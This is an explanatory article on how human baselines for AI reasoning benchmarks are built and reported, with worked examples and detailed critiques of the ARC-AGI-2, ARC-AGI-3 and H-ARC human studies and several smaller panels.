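# Human baselines for AI reasoning benchmarks: measuring what people can do without AI tools

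## What a human baseline is and what has to be decided

A human baseline is how well a stated group of people performs, under stated conditions, on a test that researchers also give to AI models. Readers use it to judge whether a model does worse than people, about as well, or better. The tests are called benchmarks, and each is a fixed set of problems with a fixed method of marking. Each question, puzzle or game in the set is called an item. A reasoning benchmark consists of items that take some working out, such as competition mathematics, logic puzzles or graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the familiar kind as having text-only tasks, output that is easy to grade, and problems that expert humans can do in several hours.

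A benchmark may not measure what its title suggests. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, found widespread gaps in construct validity, the fit between what a test measures and what its makers say it measures. Adding a human baseline does not close these gaps. If people and models both take a poor test of reasoning, their scores still show only how they compare on that test.

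### How a model gets its score

Most reasoning benchmarks mark each item right or wrong and report accuracy, the share of items right. How answers are collected and marked depends on their format. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) gave the language model GPT-3 up to five solved questions (few-shot examples), then the new question. The model produced a probability for each of the letters A to D, and the most probable letter counted as its answer. The MATH benchmark consists of competition mathematics problems without answer options. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) had models put a final answer inside a marked box, and a program compared it with the reference answer after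 standardizing the format, so that 0.5 and 1/2 count as the same.

A model can answer the same item differently on different runs, so evaluators often run each item several times. They can average the runs, take the majority answer, or count the item as solved if any of *k* runs succeeds (pass@k). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that works on AI testing, points out in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that this choice changes what the score measures. Evaluators face the same choice when they score people.

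### Why 70% means little on its own

How good a score of 70% is depends on how people do on the same test. On MMLU, blind guessing gives 25%, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at 89.8%. A model scoring 70% there is far above untrained people and well below experts. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the same score would roughly match specialists in the field, who average about 70% according to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026). It would also be ordinary on the test of everyday causal reasoning in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), where 142 people averaged 71%. But it would be a poor score on the puzzles in *Children's Intelligence Tests Pose Challenges for MLLMs?* (2026), where university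 students succeeded on at least 93% of attempts at every task and difficulty level.

### The decisions behind a baseline

A hypothetical test of 200 tile puzzles illustrates the choices. Each puzzle shows a grid of coloured tiles with one corner missing, and the test taker must fill in the corner to match the pattern. A laboratory reports that its model solves 70% of the puzzles, and someone now has to find out what people score.

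The first decision is who takes the test. A laboratory's own doctoral students would probably do better than a cross-section of the public, yet a chart could label either group "human". Romero and colleagues complain that AI research tends to use whoever is easy to get, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowdworkers, so that "human level" shifts with the sample. The remedy is to name the reference population, the people the participants are meant to represent. For general cognitive tests, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That seems right for tile puzzles but odd for questions on contract law, where the score would mostly reflect how many lawyers were in the sample. Panel sizes also vary widely, from the ten graduate volunteers in *Can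 MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) to the 458 people in ARC Prize Foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

Researchers also have to choose which items to give people. At five minutes each, 200 puzzles would take one person almost 17 hours, so participants usually get a sample. For the listening benchmark *RAIL* (2026), 24 adults worked on 640 items from a pool of about 6,000, with 20 drawn at random for each of 32 abilities. The *RAIL* researchers also recomputed the models' scores on the same 640 items. If a sample of tile puzzles happened to be easy, comparing people's scores on it with a model's score on all 200 would favor the people.

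Instructions and worked examples matter because part of a puzzle's difficulty is working out what to do. Participants might learn in advance that every tile pattern is symmetrical, see three solved puzzles, or get no help. Burnell and colleagues want people and models to have the same instructions, worked examples (if any), response format and tools.

Studies differ widely in the tools they allow. The volunteers in *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* had only the image and the question. *AwarenessBench* (2026) permitted pen and paper, calculators and electronic dictionaries, but not search engines or chatbots. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents for business tasks, the human participants could use Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. That baseline describes people working with AI, which may well be the useful comparison for an employer, but it cannot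 show what people do unaided, which is what most readers would take "human baseline" to mean.

Time and pay are the easiest conditions to leave out of a write-up. A two-minute limit would make the tile test partly a test of speed. A flat fee rewards participants for finishing quickly, while a bonus for each correct puzzle gives them a reason to keep working on the hard ones. A score under one payment scheme is therefore a poor guide to the score under the other.

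### From individual scores to one number

Say that five people try ten of the tile puzzles, with these results.

| Participant | Puzzles solved | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 7, 10 | 4 |
| B | 1, 2, 5, 6, 8 | 5 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 | 5 |
| D | 1 to 7 | 7 |
| E | 1 to 9 | 9 |

The mean is the sum of the scores divided by the number of people, here 30 divided by 5, which is 6 puzzles, or 60%. It is the chance that a randomly chosen participant solves a randomly chosen puzzle. The median is the middle score when all five are ranked, here 50%, and E's high score does not raise it. The best individual score, 90%, shows what one person in this panel could do.

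The any-solver score is the share of items that at least one person or team solved. Here it is 100%, because E solved every puzzle except puzzle 10, which A solved. The score shows whether each puzzle is within somebody's reach, but no single person on the panel solved them all. Both the best individual score and the any-solver score can only stay the same or rise as more people join, so neither means much without the size of the panel. Burnell and colleagues add that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate.

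Some studies instead use a majority vote, scoring the answer that most participants gave to each item. At least three of the five participants solved each of puzzles 1 to 8, so the majority vote scores 80%, higher than four of the five participants scored individually.

If the laboratory's model also scores 70% on these ten puzzles, it beats the mean and the median but loses to the vote, the best individual and the any-solver score. Both "above human" and "below human" would therefore be accurate. Real results also depend on the choice of baseline. On the detective cases of *Watson & Holmes* (2026), the average player scored 1.43 and the best player 1.80. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 1.45, slightly above the average and well below the best, while the same company's o3-pro beat both with 2.14. The number of attempts also needs to match between humans and models. An any-solver score pools five people's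 tries, so its nearest counterpart for a model is pass@5, not a single run.

### Three purposes

Which of these numbers is the right one depends on what the baseline is for.

One purpose of a human baseline is to check that the items are solvable, meaning that the puzzles make sense and the answer key is right. A handful of capable people is enough for this, and the any-solver score is the natural summary. The near-perfect student results in *Children's Intelligence Tests Pose Challenges for MLLMs?* serve this purpose because they justify treating full marks as attainable for models. They are weak evidence about the general public, since all the participants were students aged 20 to 25.

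A second purpose is to estimate typical ability, which requires a sample that resembles the reference population. The results can be summarized by the mean or median, but reporting the full distribution of scores is better. Burnell and colleagues propose reporting the percentage of the human sample that a model outperforms. A model that scores above the median does at least as well as half of the people tested.

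The third is to estimate expert ability, which is difficult because "expert" covers a wide range. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise* places several human groups on one capability scale, with the average human at 0.55, a skilled generalist at 1.54, a domain expert at 2.54, a committee of domain experts at 2.97 and a top performer at 4.53. If those estimates are roughly right, a domain expert is as far below a top performer as above the average human. A claim of "expert level" is therefore imprecise unless it specifies which kind of expert.

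A number collected for one purpose can mislead when it is used for another. An any-solver score of 100% on the tile test shows that the puzzles are fair, because at least one person solved each of them, but a typical person may score lower.

### Early baselines, 2019 to 2021

The human baselines for GLUE, SuperGLUE, MMLU and MATH are now mainly of historical interest because all four tests have long been too easy for models, but later studies used many of the same methods.

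GLUE was a set of nine tasks on understanding English sentences. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, hired online crowdworkers at an average of $17 an hour for the main task, trained them on each task with brief instructions and 20 examples, and collected five answers to each of up to 500 items per task. The majority vote scored 87.1, against 83.9 for the best model at the time. Nangia and Bowman called their figure conservative, with some reason, since their workers scored 4.9 points below an earlier panel of linguistics PhD students at judging whether sentences are grammatical. Models easily beat the workers at spotting duplicate questions from the website Quora, but the models had trained on 364,000 examples of the task, compared with the workers' 20. The workers' overall lead lasted only weeks, as the best model had reached 88.4 by early July 2019.

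That prompted SuperGLUE, a harder set of eight tasks, with a human score of 89.8. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, took some of the human figures from earlier papers and collected the rest from crowdworkers, again by majority vote of five. Only workers who did at least as well as the median during training could go on to the main task, so the sample was not representative even of crowdworkers. Wang and colleagues also discarded candidate tasks that people found too hard without extensive training, and others on which a model already matched or nearly matched the workers. These choices therefore account for some of the gap of almost 20 points between people and models at launch. Models later closed that gap. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) recorded a score of 90.3 for Microsoft's DeBERTa, but cautioned that this was an average and did not mean models had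 passed people on every task.

Only one of MMLU's two human figures, the crowdworkers' 34.5%, comes from people taking the benchmark itself. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated the expert figure of 89.8% from the scores of test takers at the 95th percentile in the underlying exams, such as about 87% for US medical licensing, and made an educated guess where no such score was available.

For the MATH baseline, six university students each had one hour to solve 20 problems by hand. They got 8, 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18 right, a mean of about 72%, a median of 72.5% and a best score of 90%. The student who got 8 does not like mathematics, and one of the two who got 18 is a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Hendrycks and colleagues called the comparison "rough but informative", which is fair. With 20 problems, one arithmetic mistake changes a person's score by five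 points.

### What chatbots changed

The crowdworkers behind three of these baselines worked online and unsupervised. They could cheat even without AI. Nangia and Bowman, for example, could not fully stop their workers from changing training answers after seeing the correct ones. But a model that could do the work was hard to get. In 2020, a worker who passed MMLU questions to the largest GPT-3 model would have gained about nine points, and OpenAI offered that model through a programming interface, not a chat window. After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, anyone with a browser could paste in a question and get a plausible answer within seconds. Workers paid by the item have an obvious motive to do this, and a correct multiple-choice answer doesn't show whether a person or a model chose it.

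AI contamination occurs when answers recorded as human come wholly or partly from an AI tool. If people alone would average *h*, the tool averages *a*, and a share *c* of the answers comes from the tool, the recorded mean is (1 − *c*)*h* + *ca*. For example, if people would average 60% on the tile test, a chatbot averages 95%, and a fifth of the answers come from the chatbot, the recorded human score is 67%. If the chatbot averages only 10%, the recorded score is 50%. In both cases, the measured gap between people and the chatbot shrinks by a fifth. The formula assumes that workers use the chatbot equally on easy and hard items. If they save it for items they cannot solve, a good chatbot inflates the score more.

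Majority voting helped the GLUE and SuperGLUE teams correct for careless mistakes, because people working separately tend to make different errors. It offers little protection when participants use AI tools. If three out of five people consult the same chatbot and it gets a question wrong, they are likely to submit the same wrong answer, which then becomes the majority answer.

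## Supervised sessions with members of the public

The simplest way to stop participants from passing questions to a chatbot is to test them in a room with staff present. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI series of reasoning benchmarks, did this for ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, paying more than 400 members of the public in each study to work on unfamiliar visual problems.

The foundation's stated reason for working in person was the risk of unrecorded earlier play, not chatbots. In July 2025 it put three preview games from ARC-AGI-3 online, and within about a month more than 1,200 people had played over 3,900 games. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), the foundation would not use this data for standardized scoring, because some players might have tried a game anonymously before logging in. The games test how quickly someone learns something new, so recording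 a second run as a first would make people look better than they are. The foundation instead planned a controlled study of more than 200 people, and eventually tested more than 400.

### ARC-AGI-2: grid puzzles in a conference room

An ARC-AGI-2 task shows a few pairs of grids of colored cells. In each pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most tasks have one new grid, but almost a third of those tested had two or more. Each new grid and its correct solution form a test pair.

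*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which up to 34 people at a time worked individually at computers in a conference room, usually in San Diego. After a short survey and a tutorial on the interface, each person received a random selection of tasks. Each session lasted 90 minutes, and participants earned $115 to $150 for attending, plus $5 for each task they got right. The foundation held three rounds of testing between November 2024 and May 2025, and 407 people attended 515 sessions. Some people therefore attended more than once and had practice from earlier sessions, but the paper doesn't report their results separately.

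If people could choose the puzzles that suit them, those puzzles would look easier than they are. Random assignment prevents this, but it does not control how long people spend on each puzzle. Most participants worked through their tasks in order, occasionally going back to one they had not solved. Chollet and colleagues counted an attempt whenever someone viewed a task for more than five seconds, so a person who looked briefly at a hard puzzle and moved on counted as failing it. By this definition, participants made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test pairs, and 62% of the attempts succeeded. The median attempt took 2.3 minutes.

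That 62% is one of several human scores for ARC-AGI-2. eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* reports that at launch the foundation gave the human panel's average as 60%, at $17 per task. The lowest figure comes from *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

| Human score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 100% | Share of the final tasks that at least two people solved |
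| 75% | Success rate aggregated by task |
| 66% | Share of attempted test pairs that people solved, aggregated over all attempts |
| 62% | Success rate over all 13,405 attempts, including those on tasks that the foundation later dropped |
| 60% | Average of the human panel, as given at launch |
| 53% or lower | Outside estimate for the semi-private set |

The last row, for the semi-private set, matters most for comparisons with AI because the foundation scores commercial models on those 120 tasks. The estimate is based on a chart in the technical paper, which suggests that about 4.8 people on average solved each of these tasks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that about 9 or 10 people on average tried each task, and 4.8 out of 9 is 53%.

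That may be too pessimistic. The 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test pairs average only 7.3 per pair. Dividing the same attempts by the 1,417 tasks in ARC Prize's summary gives 9.5, so the "9 or 10" may count a person twice when a task had two test pairs. If about seven people tried each semi-private task, 4.8 solvers would mean a success rate of roughly 66%. The foundation has released the test data, so anyone can check this. The LessWrong post is more convincing when it argues that the 75% figure probably depends heavily on the public training set, where the foundation put the tasks that most people solved easily.

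### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 short games, 25 of them public and 110 private. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid, presses a key or clicks on a cell, and watches what changes. Nothing on the screen explains the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

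The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes most of the procedure for the human study. Sessions lasted 90 minutes and took place at a test center in San Francisco on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. Participants attempted about nine games per session on average, with one run at each. During a run they could restart the current level at any time but could not return to a completed one. They received a prompt to finish after 20 minutes on a game and had to stop after 30. They earned a fixed fee of $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved completely.

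ARC Prize Foundation adds that nobody mentioned the foundation or AI testing to the participants. They knew which actions a game allowed but received no advice on how to play it. Withholding the purpose was sensible because people who know they are competing with a machine may try harder than usual or look up the benchmark before they arrive.

A small number of participants rushed through the games, dropping the hard ones to try as many easy ones as possible. The foundation excluded their sessions as low-effort and attributed the behavior to a misunderstanding of the pay scheme, but these participants may have understood it. With a fixed 90 minutes and $5 per solved game, they could earn the most by quickly giving up on difficult games, as the LessWrong post points out about the similar scheme for ARC-AGI-2. The paper doesn't report how many sessions were excluded or give a precise threshold.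 It also defines an attempt as a run of more than 30 actions, so someone who quit after 20 does not count as having failed. Both exclusions are reasonable if the aim is to find out what people can do when they try, but both raise the success rate by an unknown amount.

Pay probably also lowered the success rate among people whose sessions counted. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, while the median successful one took 8.1. Most people who failed had plenty of time left on that game. Some might have solved it if staying with a hard game had paid as well as moving on to the next.

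The sources give different numbers of participants. The foundation's post reports 458, while the paper reports 486, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on software that helps models play the games, also gives 486, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* rounds the number to about 500. None of them explains the difference. The post may leave out the low-effort sessions or use a count from a different date, but these are guesses. A gap of 28 people is unlikely to change any conclusion about human performance, but a reader should still be able to trace each participant from recruitment to the final dataset, as in a clinical trial.

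According to the paper, exactly ten members of the public tested each game, but in the public data most games have between 10 and 15 plays, and one has 54. The average across all 414 candidates is only seven attempts, perhaps because short runs did not count.

### The two-solver rule

In both studies, the foundation kept an item only if at least two people had solved it independently, but what counted as solving differed. An ARC-AGI-2 task passed the first screening if two participants each solved at least one of its test pairs within two tries, so a task with two test pairs could pass without anyone solving both. Chollet and colleagues report that two independent testers later completed every task in the three evaluation sets. ARC-AGI-3 is stricter from the start, because two people must each complete every level of a game the first time they see it.

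Games that failed went back to their developers, who looked at how many people completed each level and watched replays to find where players got stuck, which an accuracy score alone would not show. Players might get stuck because a mechanic was unclear or the difficulty jumped suddenly. In the public game cd82, for example, two of 11 players never got past the second level, but most of the others finished the game.

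The rule serves its main purpose well, because a game that two strangers can finish without help must work and have a discoverable goal. It is slightly stricter than the any-solver score. But it also guarantees the result that "humans solve 100%", since the foundation revised or removed any game or task that fewer than two people solved. On ARC-AGI-2, that was more than 300 tasks, judging by a chart in the technical paper.

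A human score of 100% on a leaderboard is easy to misread for this reason. The LessWrong post contrasts the 100% for ARC-AGI-2 with the 98% listed for the human panel on ARC-AGI-1, which was the score of one person who attempted all 100 private tasks. Side by side, the two numbers make ARC-AGI-2 look slightly easier for people than ARC-AGI-1, although the foundation designed it to be harder. There is no published record of any individual scoring 100% on the semi-private tasks.

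Some very hard items also pass by luck. Suppose only one person in ten can solve a game, and ten people try it. There is about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that nobody solves it and a 39% chance that exactly one person does, which leaves a 26% chance of at least two solvers. If one person in five can solve the game, the chance of passing is 62%, and if half can, it is 99%. The rule is therefore good at keeping items that most people can solve but not very good at excluding those that few can.

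Luck also inflates the success rates of the items that pass. When a game that one person in ten can solve passes, it has 2.3 solvers out of ten on average, so it looks more than twice as easy as it is. The effect is much smaller for easier games. Retesting the selected games with new people would remove this distortion, because the new results would play no part in the selection.

A low success rate can also mean the item is flawed. According to the LessWrong post, some ARC-AGI-2 tasks may have two or three equally valid answers, only one of which the answer key accepts. The foundation acknowledged at launch that certain tasks are ambiguous, and gave people and models two guesses partly for that reason. If two out of nine people solve an ambiguous task, their success shows that the official answer is a natural one, but not that the other seven reasoned badly.

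### From 100% to 42%

The foundation's table lists the number of plays and full solves for each of the 25 public games. The selection below includes the games with the lowest and highest success rates, the median game (tn36) and the total for all 25.

| Game | Plays | Full solves | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| tn36 | 14 | 6 | 43% |
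| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| All 25 games | 342 | 145 | 42% |

A member of the public playing one of these games for the first time had about a 42% chance of finishing it. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the plays ended in a full solve. The game lp85 lowers the overall figure slightly because it was harder than most and accounts for almost a sixth of all plays. The foundation does not explain why so many people played it. Without lp85, the figure is 45% (130 of 288 plays), and weighting every game equally also gives 45%.

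A full solve is a demanding standard. The best ten of the 14 bp35 players completed at least six of its nine levels, but only two count as having solved it. Across the 25 games, the 342 plays offered 2,543 chances to complete a level. The paper reports 1,614 level completions in 340 sessions on the public games, so people completed roughly 63% of the levels available to them. This percentage reflects partial progress better than the number of full solves does, although the easy opening levels raise it.

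Neither figure covers the private games, on which the foundation bases its official model scores. The foundation deliberately made the public set easier for both people and AI, and describes the private games as significantly more difficult. Typical human success on the private games is probably below 42%, but the foundation has not published the game-by-game results needed to check this.

At launch in March 2026, the foundation compared its 100% for humans with scores below 1% for the leading AI models, but the two numbers measure different things. The human figure is the share of games that at least two people finished. Under ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, a model has to complete the levels itself, and also loses points for using more actions than the median first-time player who completed the level. *momom2's Shortform* calls the comparison "basically p-hacking", which means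 adjusting an analysis until it produces the desired result. That goes too far, because the foundation states its rule for the human figure openly and the models were failing. momom2 also estimated from the paper's charts that average human performance was between 40% and 80%. Both 42% of games and 63% of levels fall within that range.

A fairer summary of the launch results would have been that people finished a little under half of the easier public games on their first try, while models made almost no progress on the harder private ones. The gap would still have been very large.

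### Phones, networks and AI tools

Supervision should make cheating harder, but the published accounts are vague about what the staff enforced. The ARC-AGI-2 paper describes staff-run sessions on individual computers, using a custom interface with minimal controls, but does not mention phones, internet access or AI tools. According to the ARC-AGI-3 paper, people can solve the games "without using external tools", and ARC Prize later added that participants had no code interpreter or scratch pad. Neither paper states whether staff collected phones, the computers could open other websites, or anyone checked screens during a session. Neither study can therefore be described as offline, meaning that participants could not reach an AI tool at all.

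For these studies, the omission probably did little harm, because the AI tools of the time did so badly on the tests. When the ARC-AGI-2 sessions ended in May 2025, no leading model had scored above 5% on it, so a participant who sent a photo of a puzzle to a chatbot would almost certainly have received a wrong answer. Models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch. If people finish 42% of games on their own, and a tenth of the 342 plays had secretly relied on a tool that never finished a game, the recorded success rate would have been 38%, slightly understating what people can do.

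That protection is gone. Later in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games, and 99.9% when run with different software around the model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in the foundation's 2026 competition scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. If a tenth of the plays in a repeat of the ARC-AGI-3 study came from a tool that always finished, the recorded human completion rate would rise from 42% to 48%.

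Participants could use AI more easily on the grid puzzles than on the games, because one photograph captures a whole puzzle, whereas a game would need a new photograph after almost every move. Anyone repeating either study should collect phones, block other websites and report that they did so, which would take little extra work because staff are already in the room.

### Who took part, how many, and at what price

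Even without a stated phone policy, these sessions have advantages over an online test. Staff can see that each participant is a real person and that nobody has brought a friend to help. They can also notice when someone stops trying.

Participants were also unlikely to have seen the games before, because most were unpublished and each person had only one run at each. The three preview games may be an exception, since they went online in July 2025 and it is unclear from the sources whether people were tested on them before or after that. People solved these three in 16 of 33 plays (48%), which is close enough to the overall rate to suggest that few had practiced. ARC-AGI-2 has a similar problem, since some of its public tasks were available before the study.

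The samples are harder to defend as representative of the general public. Participants had to reach a test site in San Diego or San Francisco and be willing to spend 90 minutes on puzzles for a little over $100. The foundation reports a mix of ages, incomes, education levels and jobs in the ARC-AGI-3 study, but did not control for demographics. It calls the group for each game a "small uncontrolled panel". These samples fall far short of the representative sample that Burnell and colleagues recommend.

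Chollet and colleagues found no clear, statistically significant link in the ARC-AGI-2 data between performance and any background factor they recorded for all participants, including occupation, programming skill and experience with puzzles. If background matters so little, an unbalanced sample biases the baseline less. But participants reported their own backgrounds, and all of them had volunteered for a puzzle session in California. The result is weak evidence about people who would never sign up, or who live somewhere with less exposure to computer games.

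Ten people per game is enough to show that a game is solvable but gives only a rough idea of how hard it is, so rankings of individual games by human difficulty are not very reliable. If five out of ten people solve a game, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 24% to 76%. For bp35, which two out of 14 players solved, it runs from 4% to 40%. Even r11l, which all ten players solved, could have a true rate as low as 72%. The overall success rate of 42% is much more precise because it draws on 342 plays, though these are not fully independent because the same person usually played several games.

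Testing more people would help, but it is expensive. ARC Prize puts the cost of the ARC-AGI-3 study at about $12.78 per attempted game, by dividing the $115 fee by nine games. At that rate, testing all 135 games on 100 people each would cost around $172,500 before bonuses, staff and rent. Attendance fees alone for the 515 ARC-AGI-2 sessions came to between $59,000 and $77,000. Few academic groups could afford this for a single benchmark, and they would have to pay again for each new set of items.

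In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) studied people playing the same 25 public games remotely rather than at a test center. They recruited paid participants through Prolific, an online platform for research studies, and asked them to think aloud while playing. Each person first had to pass a microphone check and an attention-check level. Their dataset pairs 144 successful runs by 64 people with recordings of their speech.

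The foundation's replays contain only actions, which can be hard to interpret. As Liu and colleagues point out, someone who keeps pushing an object might be experimenting, carrying out a plan or clinging to a mistaken belief. Their recordings can often show which it is. But their dataset includes only successful runs, so it has no success rate to compare with the 42% from San Francisco.

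## Remote panels and small volunteer groups

Testing people over the internet costs much less than bringing them to a test center. H-ARC, a large online study of the original ARC puzzles, paid 1,729 people $10 each, or about $17,300 before bonuses and platform fees. It collected results from about 11 people on each of 800 tasks, at roughly $2 per person per task, compared with $12.78 per game for ARC-AGI-3. However, researchers know less about who is answering online and how hard they are trying, and some participants leave halfway.

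### H-ARC: five puzzles each for 1,729 people

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested people on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the grid puzzles. Its comparison with AI is long out of date. The best system it covers solved 42% of the harder tasks, but *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reported that reasoning models came close to human accuracy, and sometimes beat it, on a related set of puzzles presented as text. LeGris and colleagues published the human data, which are still useful, in *Scientific Data* in 2025.

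LeGris and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk through CloudResearch, a service that screens them for reliability. Participants completed a tutorial, solved one simple puzzle and passed a quiz on the instructions, which they could retake as often as they liked. Each person then received five random tasks, either from ARC's 400 training tasks or from its 400 evaluation tasks, which are harder. They had three attempts at each task and learned after each attempt whether it was right. There was no time limit per task. On top of their $10 pay, they earned a $1 bonus if they solved one randomly chosen task and described the solution adequately in words.

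| Human result | Training tasks | Evaluation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average, first attempt only | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Average, two attempts | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Average, three attempts | 76.2% | 64.2% |
| Three attempts, pessimistic about dropouts | 73.3% | 55.9% |
| Three attempts, optimistic about dropouts | 77.2% | 68.9% |
| Tasks that at least one person solved | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Allowing three attempts instead of one raises human scores by more than 16 points on both sets. A model with two guesses should be compared with the human two-attempt score on the evaluation tasks, 60.2%, rather than the three-attempt score of 64.2%. This comparison still favors people slightly if the model submits both guesses at once, because participants knew their first guess was wrong before making their second.

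LeGris and colleagues label 98.8% the "best" human score, but it is the share of the 800 tasks that at least one person solved, and nobody attempted more than ten of them. The nearly identical 98% on the ARC-AGI-1 leaderboard is one person's score. A typical online worker does much worse than either score, failing about a third of the evaluation tasks.

### What dropouts do to an average

In the training phase, 90 of 783 people (11%) left before finishing, compared with 242 of 946 (26%) in the evaluation phase. If most of the people who leave are struggling, the average of the remaining answers is too high.

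LeGris and colleagues put bounds on this effect with a simulation. For each person who completed fewer than five tasks, they added enough random tasks to make five. They counted all the added tasks as failures for a pessimistic estimate and as successes for an optimistic one. They repeated each simulation 1,000 times and averaged the results.

If a share *d* of the results is missing and the observed average is *s*, the true average lies between (1 − *d*)*s* and (1 − *d*)*s* + *d*. For the evaluation tasks, *d* is 13.3% and *s* is 64.2%, so the range is 55.7% to 69.0%, almost exactly what the simulation found. For the training tasks, where 7.5% of the results are missing, the formula gives 70.5% to 78.0%. This is wider than the published range, probably because the first 241 participants were supposed to do ten tasks each, but the simulation filled in only the first five. LeGris and colleagues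 later halved the number of tasks to reduce dropout.

They consider both extremes unrealistic, since people also leave because of technical problems or boredom. That is fair, but the true figure for the evaluation tasks is probably somewhat below 64.2%. People were more than twice as likely to leave when the tasks were harder, which suggests that many left because they were stuck.

Such ranges are easy to misuse. *EasyARC* (2025) presents simpler puzzles inspired by ARC but includes no human test of them. It cites 73.3% to 77.2% as average human performance on ARC and predicts that people would do significantly better on its own puzzles. That may well be true, but the range describes only the uncertainty from dropouts on ARC's training tasks, so it can't replace testing people on the new puzzles.

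### Five smaller studies

More recent benchmarks usually come with smaller human studies. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) had people solve school mathematics problems and grade worked solutions, some of which reach the right answer through bad reasoning. *Generative evaluation of complex reasoning in large language models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced KUMO, a deduction game in which a player might have to identify a patient's disease with as few diagnostic tests as possible. *StateSight*, by a different Lin (2026), tested spatial reasoning with folded cubes, partly hidden block towers and connected regions on a grid. VisReason, the benchmark in *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?*, has 1,505 visual puzzles that range from Sudoku to working out where a photo was taken. *AwarenessBench* covers abilities such as judging one's own knowledge and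 understanding other people's beliefs.

| Study | Participants | Items per person | Pay | Aids | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 195 US adults on Prolific | 12 of 240 | $10, plus $0.10 per correct item | Calculator allowed, AI banned | 80.8% solving problems, 74.5% spotting bad reasoning behind a right answer |
| Lin and colleagues, KUMO | 92 students from 72 universities | Sets of 10, from 500 | 25, plus up to 15 for accuracy, minus 0.1 per action (no currency given) | Guidebook supplied, no stated rule on AI | Below many models on easy games, level with reasoning models on hard ones |
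| *AwarenessBench* | 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students, 12 engineers | All 153 | $70 | Calculator and dictionary allowed, AI and search banned | 62.7, 65.8 and 66.7 out of 100 |
| Lin, StateSight | 30 adults | All 60 | Not stated | Zooming in allowed; AI, search, calculators and sketches banned | 80.8% on cubes, 68.8% on towers, 64.3% on grids |
| *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* | 10 graduate students | Not stated, from 1,505 | 1,000 RMB | No tools or internet | 71.4% |

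Most of these payment schemes give people little reason to keep working on a hard item. The bonus in the mathematics study could add at most $1.20 to a $10 fee, and the $70 and 1,000 RMB payments were flat. KUMO's formula is better designed, because a correct answer was worth 1.5 and each diagnostic test or other action cost 0.1, so one more test was worth taking if it raised the chance of a correct answer by about seven percentage points. None of the studies varied the pay, so they cannot show how much pay matters. LeGris and colleagues acknowledge this limit, describing their averages as "how a paid Internet worker from Amazon Mechanical Turk will typically do" at the rate they offered.

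### Who gets in and who is counted

Some of the clearest evidence on recruitment comes from *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (Ahn, Do and colleagues, 2026), which gave two groups the same 75 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks and allowed three attempts at each. Forty people recruited from a university job board, supervised by an experimenter over Zoom, solved about 90% of the tasks. The 220 Mechanical Turk workers, who were unsupervised, solved about 80%.

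Differences between the people in the two groups probably explain some of this gap, but their pay and screen layouts differed too. The university group earned a flat $30, while the workers earned $5 plus 10 to 20 cents per solved problem. The university group saw the examples next to the answer grid, while the workers had to switch between two screens. The workers were all between 18 and 35, and 61% had at least a bachelor's degree, so they weren't a cross-section of the public either.

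The workers' average also depends on which workers are included. Ahn and colleagues started with 233 workers and excluded 13 who had solved ten problems or fewer. Assuming those 13 attempted all 75 problems, each scored at most 13%, and including them would lower the average from about 80% to about 76%.

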